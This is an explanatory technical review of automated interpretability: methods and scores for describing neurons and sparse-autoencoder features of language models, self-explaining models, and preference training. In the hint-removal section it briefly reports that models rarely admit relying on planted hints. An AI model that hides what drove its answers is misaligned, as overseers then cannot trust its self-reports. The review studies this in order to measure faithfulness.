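Huang and colleagues tested a stronger claim than Bills and colleagues had made. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that "according to GPT-4" the explanation covers most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The neuron may still activate weakly on text the explanation doesn't cover. The strict reading treats any activation above zero as firing, so it counts these weak activations as errors.

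A higher threshold would probably improve recall but not precision. Fewer stray strings would count as activating the neuron, so the strings that still counted would probably fit the explanation more often. But the neuron would also count as active on fewer of the strings that do fit, which could only lower precision. The 36% of fitting strings that produced no activation at all are errors under any threshold.

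The explanations are easier to defend against the causal test. OpenAI had stated that its method explains only how a neuron responds to input text, not what effects the neuron has. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or might count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. OpenAI also warned that its explanations describe a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neuron can detect numbers even if the model uses other neurons to store the numbers it converts into kilometres. The causal results therefore don't refute the explanations, but they do mean that nobody should use the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, at least without checking the effect.

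Some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of English. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. A less drastic remedy is to ask for plainer wording. In 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, still offered a version of OpenAI's prompt, modified to discourage openings such as "phrases related to". The modified prompt also shows the explainer which output tokens the component promotes, so the explanation doesn't have to rely on input texts alone.

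### Training on the best of many guesses

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Transluce used the same three steps on a newer target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons in 32 layers. Transluce used the simulation score both to grade the finished descriptions and to select the ones that the explainer learns from.

Llama's neurons differ from those in GPT-2. Each one computes

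$$\text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the residual stream as the block receives it, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. Because the second factor can have either sign, a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two extremes may mean different things. One neuron is at its most negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest, and at its most positive on phrases such as "the east coast". The researchers therefore wrote two descriptions for every neuron.

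The Transluce team took its example texts from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. It split these into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for the final test. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote each description from 10 to 20 passages, with double braces marking the tokens where the neuron was most active. Like Lee and colleagues, the team found that marked passages gave better descriptions than lists of numbers.

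A single explanation was often poor, so the team collected 50 for each neuron and sign, varying the passages and the worked example in the prompt to get different explanations. One neuron in the last layer activates on passages about shareholders, data sets and black holes, in English, Russian and Italian. GPT-4o-mini's guesses included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28. A guess that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", rather than topics, scored 0.86.

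The team did this for 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the best description from the passages. The tuned model learns to write in one attempt the kind of description that the original model produced only as its best of 50. The average score of the best description still rose with more attempts, following a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. The original model needed 150 attempts to match the score the tuned model reached with 50.

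The tuned GPT-4o-mini then wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron, and the best of these make up Transluce's public database. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself on the best descriptions for 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini. The team used GPT-4o-mini for the database because OpenAI's service could produce descriptions faster than the team's own limited supply of processors.

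The descriptions got worse when the model reasoned in writing before answering, or when the prompt contained more worked examples. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the guesses more alike. Variety matters more than care in each guess here, because a score picks the best one.

### A cheaper simulator

Scoring every guess with the original simulator would have been too expensive. Only a large model can predict activations from instructions alone, and the prompt is long because it needs a separator and a placeholder for every token. Most commercial models were also unusable, because their providers don't reveal the probabilities the simulator needs to compute its average.

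The team therefore fine-tuned another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator. It takes a description followed by a passage and outputs a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The correct numbers come from running the target model, so this part of the training has exact labels.

A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. They solved this in two rounds. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, good and bad, of 2,109 neurons. It was good enough to rank candidate descriptions of 2,000 new neurons. They then trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked ones and used it for everything that followed.

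Describing all the neurons cost $15,951 in fees to OpenAI and $5,174 in computing time for the simulator, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, or 13 cents per feature. Newer scoring methods that don't predict an activation for every token have cut the cost per feature to a fraction of a cent.

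A trained simulator is also more likely to favor descriptions that would not help a person. It may learn that a certain odd wording tends to accompany a certain pattern of activations, even though a person would never infer the pattern from the wording. Descriptions with that wording would then be selected, and the explainer would learn to produce them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest training simulators on the activations that people would predict from a description.

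### Comparison with a human expert

Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, one of the researchers, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons. This researcher saw the same kind of passages as the explainer and could check each description with the simulator and revise it. The researcher spent six hours and wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron, while the tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25. The simulator then scored the researcher's best description and the model's best description of each neuron on texts reserved for testing.

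| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human expert | Neurons on which the automated description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is included because the fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions much like the ones it was grading. A larger Llama model without that training scored both sides lower but ranked them in the same order, so familiar wording alone doesn't explain the result. The expert had far fewer attempts. The comparison shows that 25 cheap guesses and a good filter can match a few minutes of an expert's work, which is what matters for cost. It doesn't show that the model understands neurons better than the expert does.

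Some of the increase from OpenAI's average of 0.15 to Transluce's 0.61 must be a real advance, but the two studies used different target models, texts and simulators, and Transluce kept the best of many attempts. Changing only the simulator lowered the score for the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. Scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL, whereas in Llama they fell until layer 11 and then rose.

The test also has the weakness that Huang and colleagues described. Transluce scored each description on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones, a mix weighted even more towards strong activations than OpenAI's, so the test seldom includes a passage that would show a description to be too broad. The descriptions also don't cover what a neuron does when it is only moderately active, and the team found that neurons with a strong influence on an answer were often active at those levels.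 Explainers that read a component's vector instead of example texts don't depend on the choice of passages, but they have other problems.

### Finding and editing neurons behind an error

Transluce built the descriptions into an interface called Monitor. A user gives Llama a prompt, and Monitor finds the neurons that most affected the answer, groups them by their descriptions and lets the user strengthen them or switch them off.

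In Transluce's best-known demonstration, Llama incorrectly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Among the neurons involved, Monitor showed groups described as responding to Bible verses and to the attacks of September 11. Both topics help explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and the date 9/11 comes after 9/8. When the researchers switched these neurons off, Llama gave the correct answer.

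Few people would have thought to look for Bible verses in a question about decimals. The edit also provides evidence that the simulation score can't, because it changes the target model's behaviour. It supports the claim that these particular neurons contribute to the error. It is weaker support for their descriptions, since switching off the same neurons would have had the same effect under any description.

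Choi and colleagues point out that the descriptions were incomplete, since the "Bible" neurons were active on a text with no biblical content. They suggest superposition as a possible cause. If so, the label fits the neuron's strongest examples but misses what the neuron does in the case the user cares about.

Using the interface convinced the team that descriptions need to be precise and that a score should penalise imprecise ones. Switching off a group of neurons to correct a sum also changes the model's behaviour on every other text that activates them, and a description based on the strongest examples does little to identify those texts.

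## A model trained to explain its own internal directions

Li and colleagues at Transluce and MIT gave the explainer the component itself, as a vector, instead of example passages. Their components are directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, and one of their explainers is a copy of that model. They wanted to know whether a model has "privileged access" to its own internals, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it.

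### Inserting a vector as if it were a word

The token vectors that start the residual stream come from a fixed table, called the embedding layer. The later layers process any vector of the same length the same way, so a researcher can put a placeholder word in a prompt and replace its vector with a direction taken from inside a model.

SelfIE, a 2024 method, uses this technique without training. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the prompt asks for the meaning of a word and starts the answer with "The meaning of the word", with the direction in the word's place. The model completes the sentence. The result depends on the length of the inserted vector, so the team tried five lengths, from the original to 50 times that length, and counted only the best description.

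Models that haven't been trained to explain their own internal directions often confabulate when they try. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, say that these explanations can sound sensible and still be "entirely made up".

Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the explainer on directions whose labels were already known. The prompt asks what a feature at a certain layer means, and the correct answer is the label. Training minimises

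$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(y \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big]$$

where $v$ is the direction, $\ell$ is its layer, $y$ is the label and $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that label. Suppose the label is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.2 and then "names" a probability of 0.5. The whole label has a probability of 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.33.

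The projection matrix $\Pi_\ell$ converts the target model's vectors into vectors the explainer can take in. Llama-3.1-8B needs no projection to explain itself, but it needs one to explain Llama-3.1-70B, because the larger model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions and its own has 4,096. The team trained a separate projection for each layer, together with the explainer's other weights.

Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer, also got a projection, although its residual stream is exactly as wide as that of Llama-3.1-8B. Matching widths aren't enough, because the residual stream has no natural coordinates and nothing makes two separately trained models use the same ones. The direction that represents French in Llama would have no particular meaning in Qwen.

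The directions came from a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 131,000 features per layer. The labels came from Neuronpedia, where language models had written them from example texts. The explainer thus learns to produce similar labels directly from the directions, which is faster than the older method of using example texts.

### Scores on features, activations and differences

Li and colleagues held out 1,550 features for testing. They had a language model judge how closely each description matched the feature's existing label, without showing the model any text that activates the feature. They also measured the descriptions' simulation scores.

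They also tested two kinds of vector that the explainers had never trained on. Full activations are residual stream vectors from ordinary web text, which mix many features. Activation differences are made by subtracting one prompt's activation from another's, using pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". Neither kind has existing labels, so only the simulation score applies. All figures are multiplied by 100.

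| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulation | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
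| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Existing labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new one and returns that feature's existing label. Llama's descriptions of its own features do better than these labels on every measure, so the explainer does more than look up a similar example.

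How much training helps depends on the measure. On held-out features, it nearly doubles the judge's score over SelfIE but raises the simulation score only from 36.4 to 45.1. Some of the larger gain must come from learning how Neuronpedia's labels are worded, which affects the judge's score more directly. On full activations the gain is smaller still, from 43.3 to 49.7, although SelfIE's figure is inflated by choosing the best of five attempts. For activation differences, a nearest-neighbour search limited to features from the same layer scored 28.6, which is better than the baseline in the table and not far below Llama's 32.0.

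Llama's descriptions also had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it learned from. The team attributes this to noise in the labels. An explainer trained on thousands of labels can average out their individual mistakes, as MILAN's captioner did. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may favour typical wording.

### What the self-advantage consists of

Llama-3.1-8B explains its own directions far better than Qwen does, and on full activations it beats a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. These results support the claim that an explainer does better when it represents things in the same coordinates as the target model, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' interpretation that the explainer has privileged access.

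Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as the target model and very similar training, does just as well on all four measures. In a smaller test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1 with the judge, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. The team hypothesized that a model explains itself better than other models can, which is false in this case. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 on the same features, so it helps for the explainer to be similar to the target, but it doesn't have to be the same model.

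The 70-billion-parameter model's scores depended heavily on the projection. The team first used a projection made of random numbers, then tried training it in advance by running both models on the same web text and minimising the distance between the large model's activations and the projected activations of the small one. Although this step teaches the explainer nothing about labels, it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. On held-out features, it brought the large model level with Llama-3.1-8B, at 45.2 against 45.1.

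Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full training but can change each matrix only in a restricted way. They applied the same restriction to the random projection, which put it at a particular disadvantage. LoRA alone doesn't explain the low score, since Llama-3.1-8B did as well with LoRA as with full training, but that model had no random matrix to correct.

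The 16-point gap that remains on full activations is the best evidence for privileged access in the table. Held-out features resemble the features that the explainers trained on, so a projection learned from many examples can handle them. Full activations are less like the training features, and Llama has an advantage on them because its layers process such vectors on every text. However, the pre-trained projection aligned the two models only partly. On a measure of similarity between activations, the projected 70B model reached 21%, compared with 97% for Llama-3-8B. A better projection might close more of the gap.

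Qwen had no pre-trained projection, so it had to learn one starting from random values while also learning to write labels. The comparison with Llama therefore can't show whether Qwen does worse for that reason or because it isn't Llama.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this kind of self-advantage follows from the architecture, because a model always works in its own representational space, whereas a different model needs an extra alignment step. On this account, the result is real but isn't evidence of introspection, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. Just using them isn't enough, since every layer of a transformer uses the output of earlier layers and this isn't usually called introspection.

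A footnote by Li and colleagues fits this account. In early experiments, their explainers struggled to reproduce the labels of features from parts of the target model other than the residual stream. They suspect that a vector has to go into the same type of location it came from, and the embedding layer is part of the residual stream. If a model's access to itself were enough, those features should have been no harder to explain, since they came from the same model.

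This limits the method for attention heads and neurons. A head compares tokens using short vectors that don't exist in the residual stream, and a neuron's activation is a single number. One could instead insert the neuron's output weights, which do form a vector in the residual stream, but the description would then cover what the neuron adds to the stream, not which texts activate it.

Pepper and colleagues provide further evidence that a model can already read most of what is in its own directions. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a correction of a few thousand numbers applied to each vector before it is inserted into the model. They generated six candidate descriptions of each vector by varying the vector's length. These descriptions outperformed the labels used to train the adapter. An adapter this small can't store much information about what directions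 mean, so it must mainly convert them into a form the model can already use.

### Fewer labels, and where the errors come from

Whatever its cause, the self-advantage reduces the amount of training data needed. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final judge score on held-out features. The nearest-neighbour method reached 55% of its own final score, and Qwen reached 35%.

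With 0.8% of the labels, Llama's absolute score was about 54. Qwen's was about 25, which is worse than untrained SelfIE. A thousand examples per layer probably weren't enough for Qwen because its projection for a single layer has 16.8 million randomly initialized entries. The team describes self-explanation as about a hundred times more data-efficient than nearest neighbours, since Llama with 0.8% of the labels nearly matched the nearest-neighbour method with all of them (54 against 58.5).

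This matters most for target models whose features have no labels yet. A developer could pay for careful labels on a small sample of features and use the trained model to describe the rest. Because the sample is small, the developer could afford labels from people or from a more expensive procedure than Neuronpedia's.

Better labels would help, because many apparent failures come from poor labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the judge's lowest possible score. They attributed 43.5% of these to poor labels and 11% to the judge. In another 18%, the feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which left too few examples to characterise it. About 27% were plain errors by the explainer.

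One feature, for example, is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labels it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer's description, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", is right but scored zero.

The figure of 27% makes the explainer look somewhat better than it is. In the rarely active cases its description was wrong too, even if the task was nearly impossible. The team also checked only descriptions that disagreed with the labels, so any mistake the explainer had copied from the labels counted as a success. The judge's instructions are lenient, since they call for the top rating when the choice between the top two is unclear.

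### Predicting the effect of a swapped activation

Li and colleagues trained other explainers to predict how a change inside the target model affects its output. They used activation patching, the same kind of swap Huang and colleagues did with neurons. The target model reads a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers (France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown). They replace its activations at one token, across a block of eight or nine layers, with those from the same position in "Paris is the capital of". The answer may change to France or remain Italy.

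The explainer's input includes the prompt, the token's position, the layers involved and the replacement activation, which is averaged over the block and inserted as if it were a word. The explainer must predict whether the target model's answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is. The correct labels come from running the target model, so they don't contain the kind of guesswork that affects feature labels.

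The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right on both points. The team also trained versions that never received the activation, to see which inputs the explainers used.

| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The target itself, without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The target itself, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

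Each model again explains itself better than the other model does. But withholding the activation lowers Qwen's score by only about four points and Llama's by about three, so the explainers can get most of their correct answers without the vector they are supposed to explain.

At least half of each model's self-advantage remains without the activation. When Qwen is the target, Qwen without the activation still beats Llama with it by almost six points, compared with an original gap of ten. When Llama is the target, Llama without the activation beats Qwen with it by half of the original seven points. Each model is apparently better at guessing how a copy of itself will respond to a prompt, even when it can't read the inserted vector.

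Part of the task can also be predicted without knowing the target model's internals. For example, replacing the last token of the subject ("Rome") in the first eight layers changed Llama's answer in 1,101 of 1,203 training examples. The team partly balanced the dataset to limit such shortcuts, and its published counts can be used to check how well they still work. One such shortcut is a rule that uses only the kind of word replaced and the block of layers, and always predicts the outcome that was more common in training for that combination. Applying it requires knowing which answer on the list is correct, but not what the replacement activation was.

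On the test examples for Llama, this rule predicts whether the answer changes with 75% accuracy. Its F1, averaged over "changed" and "unchanged", is 0.74. Llama's own F1 was 0.739 without the activation and 0.775 with it. The explainer may not be using this rule, but on whether the answer changes, only the 0.036 gain in F1 is evidence that it reads the activation.

Withholding the layers or the token position made almost no difference, because Llama could learn to identify both from the prompt and the activation with 98.7% accuracy.

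### Predicting the effect of a removed hint

In the other prediction task, which involves no insertion, the target model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint at the end, such as "Hint: B". The explainer sees the same text and must predict what the target would answer without the hint. Models rarely report that they relied on such hints. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in 0.4% of cases, but it changed in two-thirds of all cases.

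In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, training helped Qwen but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's predictions exactly matched its own answers 30.2% of the time before training and 62.7% after, while Llama's rate fell from 21.0% to 18.2%. Removing the hint left Llama's answer unchanged in 63% of the test cases, so an explainer that worked out Llama's current answer and always predicted "unchanged" would have matched 63% of the time. The trained Llama failed at the task in general, so its low score is weak evidence about its access to itself.

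Li and colleagues redid this experiment for the February 2026 version. Training now raises Llama's rate of exact matches on its own answers from 8.1% to 63.8%, so the claim that Llama can't learn the task no longer holds. The useful comparison for such a score is still how often the hint makes no difference.

The first version is also inconsistent about what privileged access means. Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did, at 33.1% against 18.2%, which contradicts the hypothesis as the team had stated it. The team pointed out that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, since Llama matched only 14.6% of Qwen's answers. This pattern suggests some advantage from sharing the target's weights. One target may be easier to predict, which is a weakness of the comparison, but neither target was easier for both explainers.

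A model can have this advantage without inspecting its internals. Singh and colleagues describe how a model might predict its own behaviour by working out the answer it would give and then checking that answer for the relevant property. For the prompt without the hint, a copy of the target can do this better than another model can. The same process would explain why the patching explainers kept much of their self-advantage without the activation.

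Two other studies fit this explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour on new inputs better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of a similar but not identical model. The trained models often described their own current behaviour more faithfully than the behaviour they had trained on. The explainer and target are also similar but not identical in Li and colleagues' experiments, because fine-tuning changes the explainer while the target stays fixed.

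The advantage doesn't appear on every task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Li co-wrote, cites an experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models' temperatures. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. For descriptions of directions, those conditions include taking the vector from the residual stream and using an explainer that shares the target's coordinates.

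## Explainers for learned features: copying labels or learning from activations

Li and colleagues trained their explainer to reproduce labels written by other language models, and many of its apparent errors turned out to be errors in those labels. Two systems from 2026, SAEVerbalizer and SAEExplainer, address this problem. Both take the direction of an SAE feature and return a phrase or a sentence. SAEVerbalizer learns from the same kind of labels, but only those that pass a quality filter. SAEExplainer learns first from unfiltered labels and then from the target model's activations, which show whether texts that fit a description activate the feature.

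### Filtering the labels

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also took their labels for *SAEVerbalizer* from Neuronpedia. They first checked 200 random features of one SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and a correct label. An explainer trained on all the labels would have learned mostly from noise.

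Qwen3-30B, a language model, filtered the labels. Given each label and the feature's top texts, it rated the consistency of the texts and the precision of the label from 1 to 5, and judged whether the label fitted each text. To qualify for training, a label needed at least 4 on both ratings and had to fit at least seven of eight texts. A stricter "gold" standard required 5 on both ratings. At the layer the researchers had checked by hand, no more than a tenth of the SAE's roughly 262,000 features qualified.

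The filter can't catch a label that fits the top texts but is wrong about everything else that activates the feature.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

The target models are three sizes of Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and each explainer starts as a copy of its target. The prompt is always the same and asks the model to complete "The target concept is:". At the layer where the SAE was trained, the researchers add the feature's direction $v$ to the residual stream at the last four token positions of the prompt:

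$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \bar n = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\lVert h_s\rVert$$

Here $h_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, and $\bar n$ is the average length of the four vectors. If that average is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the researchers add a vector of length 20, whatever the original length of $v$. Unlike SelfIE, SAEVerbalizer isn't very sensitive to the length of the added vector. Its results barely changed as $\alpha$ varied between 0.1 and 1, though they collapsed at 0.01.

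During training, the layers up to the injection point keep their original weights. Changing them could change the coordinates of the residual stream at that layer, in which the SAE's directions are defined. Only the later layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix are trained to turn the direction into words. When the direction comes from a late layer, few layers are left to train. At the last layer tested in the smallest model, only three of its 26 layers were trainable.

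### Agreement with reference labels

Meng and colleagues measured reference agreement, the percentage of descriptions that a language model judged to match the feature's existing label. The broad test set has 1,000 qualified features from the whole dictionary, and the low-index set has 200 gold features from the beginning of the dictionary. The SAE's training gives these early features priority by requiring them to reconstruct activations without the later ones.

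The table shows agreement on the broad set after training on 12,000 labels, with agreement on the low-index set in parentheses. The layers run from early to late.

| Target model | First layer tested | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 19.6 (33.0) | 18.7 (27.0) | 8.9 (14.5) | 3.9 (7.0) |
| 4 billion | 32.9 (51.5) | 29.4 (44.5) | 21.9 (27.5) | 11.2 (15.0) |
| 27 billion | 48.1 (80.5) | 39.4 (62.0) | 40.3 (55.5) | 24.5 (46.0) |

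Results improve with model size but are worse at late layers, even with more labels. At the last layer of the smallest model, four times as many labels raised agreement on the broad set only from 3.9% to 5.5%. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because too little computation remains after the injection, but each layer also has its own SAE, and the features from late layers may be harder to describe.

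At the best layer, the untrained model agreed with 1.6% of the labels on the broad set. Training on 1,500 labels raised this to 36.4%, and 48,000 labels raised it to 52.3%. Low-index features needed even fewer examples, with agreement rising from 2.5% to 74.0% after 1,500 labels and levelling off at about 80.5%. This rapid early gain fits the earlier evidence that a model can already extract much of the information in its own directions and mainly has to learn what kind of answer to give.

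These percentages apply only to features whose labels passed the filter, so they don't estimate how often SAEVerbalizer would be right on a random feature. The judge is also lenient, accepting a description that is broader or narrower than the label, or that has a "strong direct logical/contextual association" with it. Meng and colleagues don't report how often it would accept another feature's label, a rate that would show how much agreement an explainer could get from generic phrases alone.

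That rate could be substantial, because many features share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled. Of these, 82.1% had exactly the same label as at least one other feature, and 101 features in 18 layers were all labelled "plural nouns". An explainer that wrote "plural nouns" for all 101 would match every label without explaining how the features differ. The experts' notes do record differences. For example, one feature was active in algebra and others in scientific text.

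Some of SAEVerbalizer's descriptions are more exact than the labels. One feature is most active on the word "forever" in every top text. Its label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's description is "forever". Another feature responds to words that begin with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci", and SAEVerbalizer's description is "gu- prefix". Reference agreement doesn't measure such improvements, because the original label would have scored just as well.

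### Other dictionaries and other target models

A new SAE for the same layer has different features, but their directions lie in the same space. Meng and colleagues therefore tested their best explainer, without further training, on a smaller SAE with about 65,000 features. Agreement on the broad set was 64.4%, higher than on the SAE used for training. Agreement on the low-index set fell from 80.5% to 56.5%, so the high agreement on low-index features is specific to the original SAE.

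Directions from another target model need translating first. As Li and colleagues did with their pre-trained projection, the researchers ran a small and a large model on the same ordinary text. They then fitted an adapter, $A(x) = Wx + b$, to predict the large model's residual-stream vectors from the small model's. A feature's direction is a change in the residual stream and not a complete state, so what matters is how the adapter's output changes when the direction is added:

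$$A(h+v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and the translated direction is $Wv$. This adapter requires no labels, and ordinary text supplies as many training pairs as needed. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper and colleagues had instead fitted adapters directly to feature labels. Their full-matrix adapter overfitted badly, with a loss of 0.64 on the training labels and 1.74 on held-out ones.

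The table compares explainers trained on each small model's own features with the large explainer, which reads the same features through an adapter.

| Features from | Explainer | Broad set | Low-index set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion model | its own | 17.6 | 35.5 |
| 1-billion model | 27-billion, with adapter | 18.2 | 39.0 |
| 4-billion model | its own | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| 4-billion model | 27-billion, with adapter | 32.8 | 49.0 |

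For the smallest model, the adapter saves the work of collecting labels without reducing accuracy. Its apparent advantage on the low-index set is less certain, because the researchers used that set to choose which version of the adapter to keep. The difference on the broad set is too small to mean much.

An explainer 27 times as large therefore barely improved the descriptions of the smallest model's features. Either the adapter loses information or the features themselves are hard to describe. If the features are hard to describe, the low scores of small models in the first table aren't due entirely to the explainer.

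### Combining and reversing directions

Meng and colleagues also injected two directions at once, each at half strength. Features described as "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together gave "love of coffee", and "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing" gave "river overflow". An explainer that had only learned to recall the label of the most similar training feature would have named just one of the two concepts, so these results are evidence that their explainer reads the vector. However, these are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

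In the last test, Meng and colleagues reversed the sign of feature directions and had the explainer describe the results. Two features with nearly perpendicular directions had been described as "lessons learned" and "lessons", and the explainer described both reversed directions as "lesson plan". It described the reversed directions of two features about recent events as "dates and years". The researchers conclude that the explainer has learned how meaning varies with the sign of a direction. But a feature's strength in a standard SAE is never negative, so a reversed direction has no defined meaning and no correct description to compare against. The test also shows that the explainer writes a fluent description even of a vector that stands for nothing in the SAE, and a user couldn't recognise such a description from its wording.

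### Learning which descriptions activate the feature

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, worked with Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer is the chat version of its target model. It receives the direction after its second layer, at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the vector already there. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the default Neuronpedia labels of 10,000 to 40,000 features, which GPT-4o-mini had written. They then trained it on feedback from the target model, using 5,000 to 10,000 new features:

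1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions of a feature, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. Another language model sees only the description and writes four short texts that fit it.
3. The target model processes the texts. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any token of any of the four texts.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, or the worst candidate if none did.

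If the six candidates score 40, 36, 33, 12, 5 and 0, the preferred description is the one with 40 and the rejected one is the one with 33, since 36 is less than 15% below the top. He et al. describe their rejected examples as plausible explanations that fail to activate the feature, but under this rule a rejected description can activate it strongly. With only four texts per candidate, the difference between 40 and 33 may come from how the model happened to word the texts.

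The researchers drop a feature if none of its candidates reaches a minimum activation, or if all six score about the same. The minimum keeps them from ranking noise, but it also means the explainer gets no feedback on the features it explains worst.

### Direct preference optimisation

Each pair shows which of two descriptions is better, but both may be wrong, and training the explainer only to copy the better one would ignore what the worse one shows. So He and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train chatbots on human preferences.

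The older approach trained a separate network to predict a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from a fixed reference copy of itself. For an input $x$, the best possible model under that objective is known in advance:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to it. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\, g(y)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to $x$. Here $g(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it is positive for answers that the model gives a higher probability than the reference copy does. A standard model of preferences holds that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)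 - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss that contains no reward network at all:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

At the start of training, the explainer and its reference copy are identical, so $g$ is zero for both descriptions and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training makes the winning description twice as probable as before and the losing one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update is weighted more heavily when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

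The activations don't appear in this loss. They only determine which description scores best, so the margin between that description and the others has no effect on the loss.

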